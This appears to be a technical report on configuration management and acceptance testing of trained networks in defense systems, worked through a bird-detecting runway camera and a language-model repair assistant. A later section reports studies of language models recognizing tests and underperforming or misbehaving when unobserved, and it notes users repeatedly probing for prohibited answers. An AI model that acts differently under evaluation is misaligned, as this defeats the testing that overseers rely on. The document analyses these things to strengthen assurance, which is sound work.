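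Retrofits can also stall partway. In the table, base B still has version 2.4, so controllers who transfer from there to base C will see more alarms than they are used to. Support staff have to keep manuals and spares for both versions. Five independent changes, each installed in only some units, can produce up to 32 configurations (2⁵). To limit the number of configurations, a program can save up routine changes and introduce them together at the start of a new block of production units, all with the same configuration.

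A search of the records can also miss a unit if a repair was not recorded. Suppose a technician at base C replaced a cracked lens in unit 0024 with one from the new supplier and did not record the repair. A search for the new lens would list the ten units at base D but not unit 0024. If a fault affects safety, each base should check the markings on its lenses as well as the records.

### Frequent software releases

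Taking 90 days to decide on a change may suit a new lens, but software developers may want to release a new version every two weeks. If every release needed a routine board decision that took the full 90 days, about six releases would be waiting at any time.

The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's 2024 process sets the same 90-day target for hardware and software. Its main provision for speed is automation, and it cites DoDI 5000.88, the department's engineering instruction, which requires programs to use automated tools to control their baselines, track changes and keep an audit trail. Organizations can use their own procedures if they meet the intent of the standard process.

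These measures make the paperwork faster, but someone still has to assess each change. The center requires cybersecurity and airworthiness assessments of every change request and formal proposal, and its schedule allows seven days for each type. Even if both ran at the same time, they could take half of a two-week release cycle.

A program can reduce the number of decisions by combining several software changes into one version, as MIL-HDBK-61A suggests. With quarterly releases, the board would make only four decisions a year, but a routine correction might wait three months. Alternatively, the government can control only the performance specification and leave the code to the contractor. Most new versions then need no ECP, but the government depends on the contractor to test each release properly and to recognize when a change needs government approval.

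If the government does control the code, the definition of a minor change matters. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center defines a Minor change as one that has little or no significant effect on function, performance or interchangeability and meets none of the criteria for a Major change. A release that only tidied the code might qualify. Under the Space and Missile Systems Center's 2015 wording, the same release would be Major because it alters the product baseline, and would have to go to the board.

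## Defining the configuration item when the product contains a trained network

Suppose the contractor proposes version 3.0 of the detection program, which uses a trained neural network to recognize birds. The camera, the processor board and the alarm message stay the same. Hand-written code still shrinks each picture, compares a score from 0 to 1 with the 0.55 threshold, and sends the alarm. But the network now calculates the score using rules that nobody wrote.

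### How training produces the weights

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. Programmers write the order of the calculations, known as the architecture, but they don't choose most of the numbers in it. Those numbers are the weights, and the camera's network has 25 million of them. The contractor obtains them in five steps:

1. People label 200,000 pictures as "bird" or "no bird".
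2. A computer gives every weight a random starting value.
3. The computer calculates scores for a small group of pictures and measures how far they are from the correct answers, which are 1 for a bird and 0 for anything else.
4. It works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 with other groups until the scores stop improving on a separate set of pictures.

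A network with only two weights shows the arithmetic. Suppose it scores an object from its contrast, *x*₁, and its speed, *x*₂:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)))

If both weights start at 0, every object scores 0.5. The next training example is a bird with a contrast of 2 and a speed of 1, so the correct score is 1. With a common measure of error, the computer adjusts each weight as follows:

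new weight = old weight + step size × (correct score − score) × input

With a step size of 0.1, *w*₁ becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.1 and *w*₂ becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05. The same bird now scores 0.56, which is a little closer to 1.

The final weights depend on the pictures and labels, the training code, and settings such as the step size. They also depend on the random seed, a number from which the computer generates the starting weights and the order of the pictures. After training, the contractor freezes the weights and copies them to every camera unit, so this network, unlike some, does not continue to learn in service.

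The design description for version 2.4 gave a minimum object size in pixels, and an auditor could look for the same number in the source code. The new network may also miss very small birds, but no single line of code or weight contains that limit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that developers of such a system let the network learn a procedure for finding the answer from examples instead of designing one themselves, and that the resulting numbers generally have no straightforward meaning. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, similarly observe that the design of a machine-learning system determines how it learns, but not what it learns.

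The same guidebook treats AI programs with human-written rules as "just software", to which standard test methods apply. By that distinction, version 2.5 was ordinary software, even though it did the same job as version 3.0.

### Six assumptions behind the audits

The rules for the FCA and PCA depend on six assumptions, which are reasonable for a hand-written program:

1. Someone can draw a boundary around the item and name everything inside it. NASA has auditors check that every configuration item meant for a release is in it, at the correct version, which is possible only if someone has listed the items.
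2. A design description exists, and auditors can compare the product with it. In a software PCA, they check the description against the source code.
3. The written requirements cover what matters to users, since the contractor has to correct only shortfalls against them.
4. The tested unit represents the delivered ones, as the FCA rules require of a prototype.
5. Engineers can tell which functions a change may affect, so not every ECP needs a complete retest.
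6. The item changes only when someone approves and records the change. Without this, a baseline would soon stop describing the units in service.

A program has to define the boundary of the configuration item before it can plan either audit, and a trained network makes this harder because many things outside the weights can affect the result.

### What can change the product's behavior

The bird detector is a fairly simple case. Suppose the air base also wants a repair assistant that answers technicians' questions about the camera. The assistant uses a large language model, a neural network trained on text. The table lists what could change the behavior of each product:

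| Part | Bird detector | Repair assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 25 million numbers | Billions of numbers |
| Architecture code | Order of the calculations | Order of the calculations |
| Input processing | Shrinks each picture | Splits each question into short pieces of text |
| Numerical precision | One byte per weight | Two bytes per weight |
| Serving stack | Processor board and its mathematical library | Servers, their software, and a setting for how much answers vary |
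| System prompt | None | Standing instructions, such as "Answer only from the manual" |
| Tools | None | A search of the spare parts catalog |
| Retrieved data | None | Manual pages that the system finds for each question |
| Filters | Code that ignores objects below the horizon | A second network that blocks unsafe repair advice |
| Routing | None | Easy questions go to a smaller model |

Numerical precision is easy to overlook. At four bytes per weight, the bird detector's weights would take 100 megabytes, so the contractor rounds each one to a single byte to fit them on the board. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the 256 available values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding can move a weight by up to 0.004. A bird that scored 0.552 before rounding might score 0.548 afterward, just below the threshold, and the tower would get no alarm.

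The repair assistant can change even if nobody changes the network. If someone corrects a wrong screw size in the manual, the assistant may give a different answer. An auditor who had recorded only the weights would have no record of what caused the difference.

Training data, training code, training settings and random seeds belong in a separate list because they were used to produce the weights but are not in the camera. Correcting a label in the training set would not change what unit 0008 detects. The contractor still needs these records to investigate a fault or train a replacement. The product baseline for a missile motor already includes the process for curing the propellant, and a program could include the training process in the network's baseline for the same reason.

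The same document can belong in both lists. If the contractor used the camera manual to train the repair assistant, that copy explains the origin of the weights. If the assistant also looks up the manual when it answers, its behavior depends directly on the copy it looks up, and technicians need to know which revision that is.

### Two products from one set of weights

A cryptographic digest of its weights is not enough to identify an AI product, as the current products of the AI company Anthropic show. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the two as "the same underlying model". Fable is available to anyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the release's technical report, describes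 the more permissive safeguards in Mythos as the only difference.

When Anthropic launched an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, it explained how the safeguards worked. Separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. If they flag a request to Fable 5, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. In more than 95% of Fable sessions, no switch occurred and Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. Anthropic also planned a version of Fable 5 for biology researchers that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones, so one set of weights would serve three products.

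The safeguards can also affect performance on unrelated work. paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks did not involve cybersecurity. An evaluator who tested Mythos 5.1 and applied the score to Fable 5.1 because their weights matched would have overstated the performance Fable 5.1 users get.

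paddo also reports that in Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 took place on the fallback model. An audit limited to Fable's own weights would have missed the component where the failures occurred. A parts list for Fable therefore needs the shared weights, the classifiers, the fallback model and the rules for switching between models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September release calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "two configurations" of one model, as a configuration manager would. Even the product name may not be specific enough, because Anthropic said at the June launch that it would keep refining Fable 5's safeguards. Two customers using "Fable 5" a month apart could therefore have different classifiers. A defense program that buys such a service should ask the supplier for a version identifier that changes whenever any of these parts changes.

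### What standards and guidance ask programs to identify

A bill of materials lists a product's parts. CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats for listing software components, usually with their versions, suppliers and digests. CycloneDX added entries for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in 2024. A list that includes such entries is often called a machine-learning bill of materials, a term that also appears in a glossary on the Defense Department site Code.mil.

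For version 3.0, such a list could include the weights file, the hand-written code, the mathematical library and the training pictures. An auditor could then calculate the digest of the weights in unit 0008 and compare it with the list. But the list is not a baseline, because a contractor could supply an accurate list for a network that nobody had approved.

Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, argues that these lists are also too narrow for agentic systems, in which language models use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. The lists mainly describe software packages, datasets and build processes, but an agentic system's behavior also depends on its prompts, tools and policies. This objection applies more to the repair assistant than to the bird detector. The contractor could add the assistant's system prompt to the list as a file, but would also need to record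 which tools the prompt relies on and who approved the combination. Quessadda-Vial compared five commercial platforms for managing language-model applications and found that all five kept versions of prompts, but none had a built-in way to establish a baseline for the whole system.

Aviation has the most developed proposal for setting the boundary. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation equipment standards, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. It is drafting a standard that SAE numbers ARP6983 and EUROCAE numbers ED-324. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and a target publication date of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

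The draft defines a "machine learning constituent" as one or more models and the data processing needed to run them. Developers treat the combination as a single entity when they show it is safe. For the bird detector, the constituent would include the network and the code that shrinks each picture, but not the training pictures. The first edition covers only networks that learn from labeled examples and do not change in service, and it excludes the most safety-critical uses.

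Regulators disagree about how much weight to give a network's origin. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the European and US approaches from the perspective of aircraft and avionics makers. Europe's aviation safety agency expects the developer to document the whole path from raw data to finished model, so that the delivered model corresponds to a known dataset and training setup. The developer must also document any conversion of the model for the aircraft's computer and show that it does not degrade the model's behavior. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft standard focuses on the development process instead of evaluating the deployed model. It wants evidence about that model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly.

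A program needs to identify both the installed parts and the records of their origin. Tests of the finished unit could reveal that rounding the bird detector's weights had pushed the scores for some birds below the threshold, which a complete training record would not show. But those tests might not reveal that the training set contained almost no starlings.

The Defense Department has published guidance but no list of required configuration items. Its test guidebook covers the evaluation of datasets, the models trained on them and the systems that contain those models, so a program that follows it needs to identify all three. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes an AI system as many parts operating as a whole and warns that the system may change during operation as people update the training data or add models.

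### One item or several

The usual questions for choosing configuration items still apply, including whether someone could test or buy the part separately. For the bird detector, the simplest choice is to treat the detection program as one item containing the network, the picture processing and the alarm code. The contractor tests and releases them together, and the network's scores are unreliable if the pictures reach it at the wrong size. The weights should still have their own version number and digest within the item, because a programmer could otherwise replace them without changing any source code.

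The draft aviation standard allows the constituent to be part of a larger item, as it is here. It also allows a constituent to contain several items, which might suit a later camera that ran the network on a specialized chip from one company and processed the pictures with software from another.

The government may prefer to make the network a separate configuration item if it expects to buy a better network from a rival. It then needs an interface document that specifies the picture size, the order of the colors and the meaning of the score. The meaning of the score is the hardest to specify because two networks may be equally good at telling birds from insects, but one may give most birds 0.9 and the other 0.6. If a technician installs the second network and leaves the threshold at 0.55, the unit may miss birds that it would have caught with a lower threshold.

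Separating the weights can also change what the developer has to prove. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines this under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. A file of weights seems to fit the standard's category for data files that influence a program without changing its executable code. But the developer must verify all the behavior that results from such a file, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network. They instead treat the trained network as a detailed software requirement, from which programmers write the code.

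The repair assistant probably needs several configuration items, because the manuals already have their own revisions and approvals and other applications may share the servers. The Defense Department's cybersecurity guide makes a similar division between a model and the infrastructure beneath it, whose existing security protections can sometimes cover the model. If a commercial supplier provides the language model and keeps the weights private, the government can't control the weights as a configuration item. It can still control the system prompt, the tools and the manuals, and specify in the contract which version of the model the supplier must provide.

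Training data can be a separate configuration item even though no unit contains it. If the government might hire another company to retrain the bird detector, it needs the pictures, the labels and the right to use them. If it will always return to the original contractor, it may only need to require that contractor to keep the dataset and record its digest.

### Whether existing configuration management is enough

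Nobody appears to have published an account of an FCA or PCA of a trained network under those names. The closest work is probably Quessadda-Vial's model, which adapts configuration items and baselines to agentic systems. It treats each prompt, tool or model as a separate item with its own versions and links to the items that depend on it. When one item changes, the software follows the links and marks every item that the change might affect. Quessadda-Vial tested the method on configurations from three programming frameworks and found that it preserved the information needed to manage them, but did not test whether the resulting systems did their jobs well.

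One view is that established configuration management works for trained networks, as long as the program adds the data and weights to its list of items. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the aviation standard's configuration management objectives mostly do not depend on the technology, so developers can meet them for machine learning at any safety level. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) takes this approach and places models, datasets and parts of the user interface in one baseline.

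Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a practical precedent, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and process, and its test results. The company and the FAA then agreed on a way to show compliance within the existing approval process. But the network replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power, so engineers presumably had another way to calculate the right answer. The bird detector has no such algorithm to check against, and its developers depend on people's labels.

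The opposing view is that configuration management controls a design through its description, and a trained network has no description that a reviewer can use. SAE International and EUROCAE contrast conventional source code, which engineers can trace to the functions it serves, with a machine-developed design, which nobody can trace in this way. Dmitriev and colleagues agree that connecting particular weights to particular functions is practically impossible. Their method works at Level D, the second lowest of the aviation standard's five safety levels, because the standard's objectives for detailed requirements do not apply there. The bird detector might not qualify for that level, since a missed bird can bring down an aircraft.

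Both views are right about part of the problem. With a digest for each file, existing methods can establish exactly which network is in unit 0008, but they do not give the government a way to read the network and judge what it will do. For version 2.5, the board could work out the likely effect of the lower threshold from the code. An ECP for a retrained network would replace one file of 25 million numbers with another, and the board would have to judge it from the changes in training and the test results.

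## Testing a trained network against its requirements

Nobody can read 25 million weights and predict what the bird detector will do, so the government has to rely on test results even more than it did for the hand-written program. The steps of an FCA stay the same, but a trained network weakens two of the assumptions behind them: that the written requirements cover what matters to users, and that the tested unit represents the delivered ones.

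### Requirements for a bird detector

Most of the camera unit's specification still works for version 3.0. The network receives a picture and calculates one score, so it can contribute to only two kinds of mistake, missed birds and false alarms. The specification limits both, and observers beside a runway can count them.

With the one-line requirement to detect 95% of birds at 1 km, testers are more likely to overlook an important condition when the detector is a trained network than when it is hand-written code. For example, if most of the birds in the training pictures were flying against the sky, the network may miss birds in front of a hangar. If a programmer had written a rule that depended on the background, a reviewer could have found it in the code and asked for a test. With the network, testers have to think of trying a hangar background without that clue.

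The government and the contractor can reduce the risk by naming kinds of bird, light, weather and background in the specification. They can name only the conditions they think of, but the auditors can then see which of those the contractor tested.

### Requirements for a language model

The repair assistant is much harder to specify because technicians can type anything and the language model can reply with almost anything. Suppose the specification requires correct answers to 95% of questions about maintaining the camera. A technician may also ask the assistant to draft a complaint to a supplier, explain what to do after an electric shock, or decide whether a foreign visitor may see a drawing. The assistant will probably respond to all three requests, even though the specification doesn't cover them.

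If the advice about electric shocks is wrong, the government would therefore normally have to add a requirement and pay for the correction. The new requirement would cover electric shocks but no other subject missing from the requirements.

One remedy is to require the assistant to decline any question that isn't about camera maintenance. Testers can then check a single boundary with sample questions from each side, although the buyer and supplier still have to agree on whether the assistant should answer questions about cases such as an electric shock from the camera. A supplier of a general-purpose model can't restrict it this way, because customers buy such a model for its breadth.

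Another remedy is a prohibition that covers every subject, such as "must not give dangerous advice". Auditors would need a definition of "dangerous" and a consistent way to score answers. Even then, the network could give any number of harmless answers in testing and still give a dangerous one later.

### The Defense Department's advice on testing

Testers cannot try every possible input, even for hand-written software, but they can use the rules in the code to choose good ones. If a program ignores objects smaller than four pixels, they test it with objects of three, four and five pixels and have good reason to expect that eight will work too. A trained network has no written limits like this to guide their choice.

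In its February 2025 guidebook on testing AI, the Department of Defense concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It gives five main reasons, which the camera unit can illustrate:

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Outputs are hard to predict | Nobody can calculate how the network will score herons without running it on pictures of herons |
| Small changes in the input can matter | A slightly brighter picture lowers a starling's score from 0.56 to 0.54, and the tower gets no alarm |
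| Some models are complex and opaque | Engineers can't find the weights responsible for a missed bird |
| Models have a great many parameters | Testers can't examine 25 million weights one at a time, as they might a program's settings |
| Outputs depend on the training data in complex ways | Extra pictures of starlings may also change the scores for gulls |

The department adds that developers normally change these systems quickly. Together, these factors make it hard to generalize from one test to the broader judgment an acquisition decision requires.

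It proposes four responses. The first is to involve testers from the start of development, when they could notice that the training pictures contain few starlings. Testers should also help write the requirements and check that each one is testable in practice as well as in principle. Their measurements should inform how people use the product. If early tests show poor results at dusk, for example, the air base can plan to keep a lookout in the tower then.

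The remaining proposal is to supplement physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Engineers might prove that no change in brightness of up to 2% can push the score for a particular picture of a starling below the threshold. Such a proof covers more variations than any test could, but it applies only to that picture.

This advice suits the bird detector better than the repair assistant. The department left the testing of generative AI, which includes language models, to future releases. In June 2025, Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, invited people to take part in a second version. The department does not appear to have published one. In early 2026, the list of guidance that accompanies the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* still named only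 one AI guidebook, without a second edition. (The Department of Defense now also uses the name Department of War.)

The Department of Defense's separate manual for operational testers, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. An FCA team can use the testers' results, but it still needs a specification to compare them with.

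### How many trials a rare failure needs

The bird detector may miss one bird in twenty. The limit for dangerous advice has to be far lower. Suppose the specification allows the repair assistant to give such advice in no more than 1 in 10,000 answers. The formula for birds gives the number of trials the contractor needs, without a single failure, to demonstrate this with 95% confidence:

0.9999^*n* ≤ 0.05

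*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

For rare failures, the answer is always close to three divided by the failure rate:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 1 |

A shorter test is weak evidence. A model that fails on average once in 10,000 answers has about a 90% chance of giving 1,000 answers without a failure.

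The acceptable rate of dangerous answers depends on how many questions the product will be asked. If technicians at the four air bases ask 200 questions a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one dangerous answer about every 50 days. At the same rate, a commercial model that answers a million questions a day would give about 100 dangerous answers a day.

Generating 30,000 answers is easy, but checking them at five minutes each would take one technician 2,500 hours, more than a year's work. The contractor could have another program check them, but that program will miss some failures. If it detects only 80% of dangerous answers and finds none in 30,000 trials, the test demonstrates an upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers of about 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

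The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the contractor writes 300 questions and rewords each one 100 times. Repetition has some value because the assistant may answer the same question differently each time. But if dangerous answers depend on the subject of the question, such as how to discharge a capacitor, the contractor has tested only 300 subjects. A test with no failures would then support an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on the failure rate.

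### When test inputs differ from real use

The calculation also assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of what the product will meet in service. Suppose an early candidate for version 3.0 detects 98% of gulls but only 80% of starlings, because the training set contained so few of them. The contractor tests it at a coastal air base with 900 gulls and 100 starlings. The expected detection rate is:

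0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%

At an inland base where half the birds are starlings, the same network would detect 89% of birds. It would fall below the required 95% at any base where more than one bird in six is a starling. Testing on more birds at the coast wouldn't help, because it would only give the contractor a more precise estimate of the coastal rate.

The specification can prevent this by setting a separate test for each important condition. For example, it might require 300 gulls and 300 starlings in daylight and the same numbers at dusk, with no more than 8 misses in any of the four groups. A network that detected only 95% of the birds in one group would have about a 3% chance of passing that group's test. The early candidate would probably miss about 60 of the 300 starlings in daylight and about 60 of the 300 at dusk.

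This plan is demanding for the contractor. A network that detected 98% of the birds in every group would have only a 52% chance of passing all four tests, while one that detected 99% would have about a 99% chance. Every extra condition also multiplies the number of groups to test. Eight kinds of bird in three kinds of light and two kinds of weather make 48 groups, or 14,400 birds.

Some conditions will still be missing from the list. The Department of Defense's companion *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". For example, if the contractor tested the camera unit at a base only in summer, its performance in the first snowfall there could be unknown.

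People who deliberately look for failures cause a different problem. Some users of a general language model want answers that its supplier has prohibited, and they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one prohibited answer. Once a user finds wording that works and shares it, others may succeed almost every time.

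A random sample of ordinary questions can't measure this risk, because the people asking don't choose their questions at random. The contractor can employ specialists to look for failures, and each failure they find is useful evidence. If the specialists find none, the auditors know only that those people did not succeed in the time they had.

### Results from a different configuration

In one respect, a network satisfies the rule about representative units better than hardware does, because copies of a weights file can be identical, whereas even cameras from the same factory differ slightly. Testing one copy then tests them all, as long as the rest of the system is also the same. For version 3.0, the contractor therefore has to run the rounded weights on the camera's own processor board. Published results for language models have often come from a configuration that most users did not have.

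In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model that anyone could download. On LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, Meta entered a different version that it had customized to appeal to voters. This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) found that in these the customized version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

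Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its launch announcement, which Willison quotes, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", and the leaderboard entry had "Experimental" in its name. Customized entries were not specifically forbidden, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but readers were not told that the results did not apply to the model they could download. LMArena changed its policies and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer". According to AINews, several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than the unmodified version when LMArena tested it.

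An accurate label was therefore not enough. At an FCA, the contractor would also have to list the differences between the tested and delivered versions and show that each result still held for the delivered one. Meta's customization affected what the voters were judging, so the result would not have carried over.

OpenAI's o3 model changed between its test and its release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 an early version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. With 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI released o3 the following April and confirmed to ARC Prize that this model differed from the one tested in December. The released model scored 41% on its low computing setting and 53% on medium, according to The Decoder.

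The settings may not correspond between the two versions, so these scores don't isolate the effect of changing the model. The December results came from a single version, so they show that the amount of computing can matter a great deal. An FCA matrix for a language model should record the compute setting beside the version number. ARC Prize handled the discrepancy well by adding a notice to the original results, much as an auditor would mark a test record as no longer applying to the delivered product.

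A language model's configuration also includes the interface through which people use it, as tests of election information illustrate. In 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven AI services questions that voters commonly ask. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten.

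Before applying these rates to a product, an FCA team would ask whether the testers had used each company's developer interface or its public website or app. The developer interface, which programmers use to build a model into their own products, may lack safeguards that the website or app has.

Suppliers objected to an election test on these grounds in 2024. Meta told the reporters who ran it that using developer interfaces made the test "meaningless", according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. The reporters acknowledged that chatbot versions might perform differently, but argued that voters may unknowingly use the developer versions through other companies' apps. Anthropic explained in Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* that its election safeguards would reach its own chatbot first. AlgorithmWatch, which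 has also tested election answers, partly agrees with the suppliers, saying that developer interfaces alone do not allow fully realistic investigations.

Both sides have a point, because the website and the developer interface are separate products with separate users. The contract should specify which one the government is buying. If the repair assistant will use the developer interface, the contractor has to test it through that interface, and good results from the public website don't count.

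### Models that recognize a test

A test result can mislead even when the tested and delivered configurations are identical. Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, and some may behave differently when they recognize a test. A model might be more careful than usual, deliberately underperform, or take a harmful action because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The test could make the model look better or worse than it is.

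*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could recognize a test. It used 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. A record scored higher when more of the answers pointed to a test.

The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. The 12 models achieved between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

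These figures measure what a model can do when asked, so Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. That limit depends on the models answering honestly, which the researchers did not test. The records of real use came from public collections that may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Other researchers count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it is being tested. The results vary widely. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In different tests, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models mentioned being tested extremely rarely. Such counts are a lower limit on how often models recognize tests, because a model may recognize one without writing that down.

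There is some evidence that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior, though it does not necessarily do so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mention that it was being tested, the model became more likely, in some cases, to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. In those cases, the results of the ordinary tests would have been too favorable.

This undermines the calculation for rare failures. If the repair assistant is more careful when a question looks like a test, 30,000 clean trials establish a failure rate only for questions that look like tests. More such trials would not correct the error. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognizable each test is with its results, and an FCA matrix could include that measure. The contractor could also use questions that technicians have actually asked, which would be more representative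 in any case.

The bird detector is much less exposed to this problem. Its network scores one picture at a time and was trained only to separate birds from everything else. The contractor still has to make sure the test pictures resemble those from a working runway, because a network may score unfamiliar pictures badly.

### How other products manage without complete testing

Engineers and regulators already accept many products they can't test completely. Firing a round of ammunition destroys it, so the maker fires a sample from each lot and the buyer accepts the rest if the sample passes. A medicine trial with 3,000 patients may easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000. Regulators approve the medicine for stated uses and doses, then collect reports from doctors and patients. On this view, a trained network also needs a statistical test, stated limits on its use, and monitoring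 in service.

The argument is convincing for the bird detector. The four groups of 300 birds provide the statistical test. The government can limit use to the conditions in those tests and keep a lookout in the tower at other times. Controllers will notice false alarms, but the unit's own records won't show the birds it missed, so monitoring also requires observers. They could log 100 birds a month at each of the four bases. If the detection rate fell from 98% to 90%, they would see about 40 misses a month across the bases instead of 8.

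Monitoring is also the best way to assess models that recognize tests, because it measures behavior in real use. It can gather evidence quickly. A supplier that reviewed a random 1% of a million daily answers would have reviewed 30,000 in three days. But if 1 in 10,000 answers were dangerous, users would have received about 300 dangerous answers by then. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each answer can do and how soon the supplier can correct the fault.

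The comparison with ammunition and medicine is weaker for a general model. A regulator approves a medicine for particular illnesses, while customers buy a general model for tasks that nobody has listed. A defective round is usually one among many good ones, but a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy and can affect all its users on the same day. The evidence also applies only to the tested configuration, and a supplier may update a model every few weeks. The three measures can therefore support limited claims about particular uses, but they can't replace the missing list of functions.

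### What the certificates could truthfully state

An FCA sub-team can check the contractor's procedures and reports for a trained network as it would for any other product. Whether the sub-team can certify that the design meets the specification depends on what the specification covers and how well the tests sampled it.

Suppose the contractor adds starlings to the training set, retrains the network and passes all four tests. A truthful certificate for the detector might read:

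> Unit 0003 ran version 3.0 with the weights, threshold and processor board identified in the attached list. It was tested on gulls and on starlings, each in daylight and at dusk, and missed at most 8 of 300 birds at 1 km in each of these four conditions. This demonstrates, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 95% in each condition. The contractor has not tested detection in snow or fog, or with other kinds of bird.

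The specification requires 95% of all birds and makes no exception for snow, so the last sentence would leave an open action item. The contractor would have to run the missing tests, or the government would have to approve a change that limited the requirement to the tested conditions.

For a general model that the air bases plan to use for many kinds of work, the sub-team could certify much less:

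> The contractor tested the model version, instructions, tools, filters and computing setting in the attached list, through the interface that the air bases will use. Reviewers found no dangerous advice in answers to 30,000 maintenance questions, chosen independently and at random from those that technicians asked last year. If the reviewers missed nothing and the model behaves the same way in service, this shows with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous advice for such questions is below 1 in 10,000. The test does not establish the rate for other subjects or for users who try to get dangerous advice. The sub-team could not determine whether the model recognized the questions as a test.

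## Comparing a trained network with its documentation

In a software PCA, the auditors normally determine together whether the unit contains the approved program and whether that program matches its design description. With a trained network, they can determine with near certainty whether the unit contains the approved network, but they can only partly determine whether that network matches its design description.

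| PCA step | Result for version 3.0 of the detection program |
|---|---|
| Confirm part, serial and version numbers | Works as before |
| Compare the installed program with the approved one | Works, with a separate digest for the weights |
| Compare the design description with the source | Works for the hand-written code and the order of the network's calculations, but not for the weights |
| Rebuild the program from its source | Works for the code, but retraining the network gives different weights unless the contractor has prepared for it |
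| Check the manufacturing instructions | Works, and now covers the procedure for rounding the weights and loading them onto the board |
| Repeat the acceptance tests | Works, and can include exact scores for a set of stored pictures |

### Identifying the weights

Networks are easier to identify than hardware because copies of a weights file stay identical, while lenses get scratched. Once the auditors have checked the file in unit 0008, they also know the contents of any other unit's file that has the same digest.

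A technician at an air base still needs a trustworthy copy of the approved digest, which a digital signature can provide:

1. The contractor calculates the digest of every file in the release and lists them.
2. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the contractor holds.
3. The technician confirms the signature with the contractor's public key, then recalculates the digests and compares them with the list.

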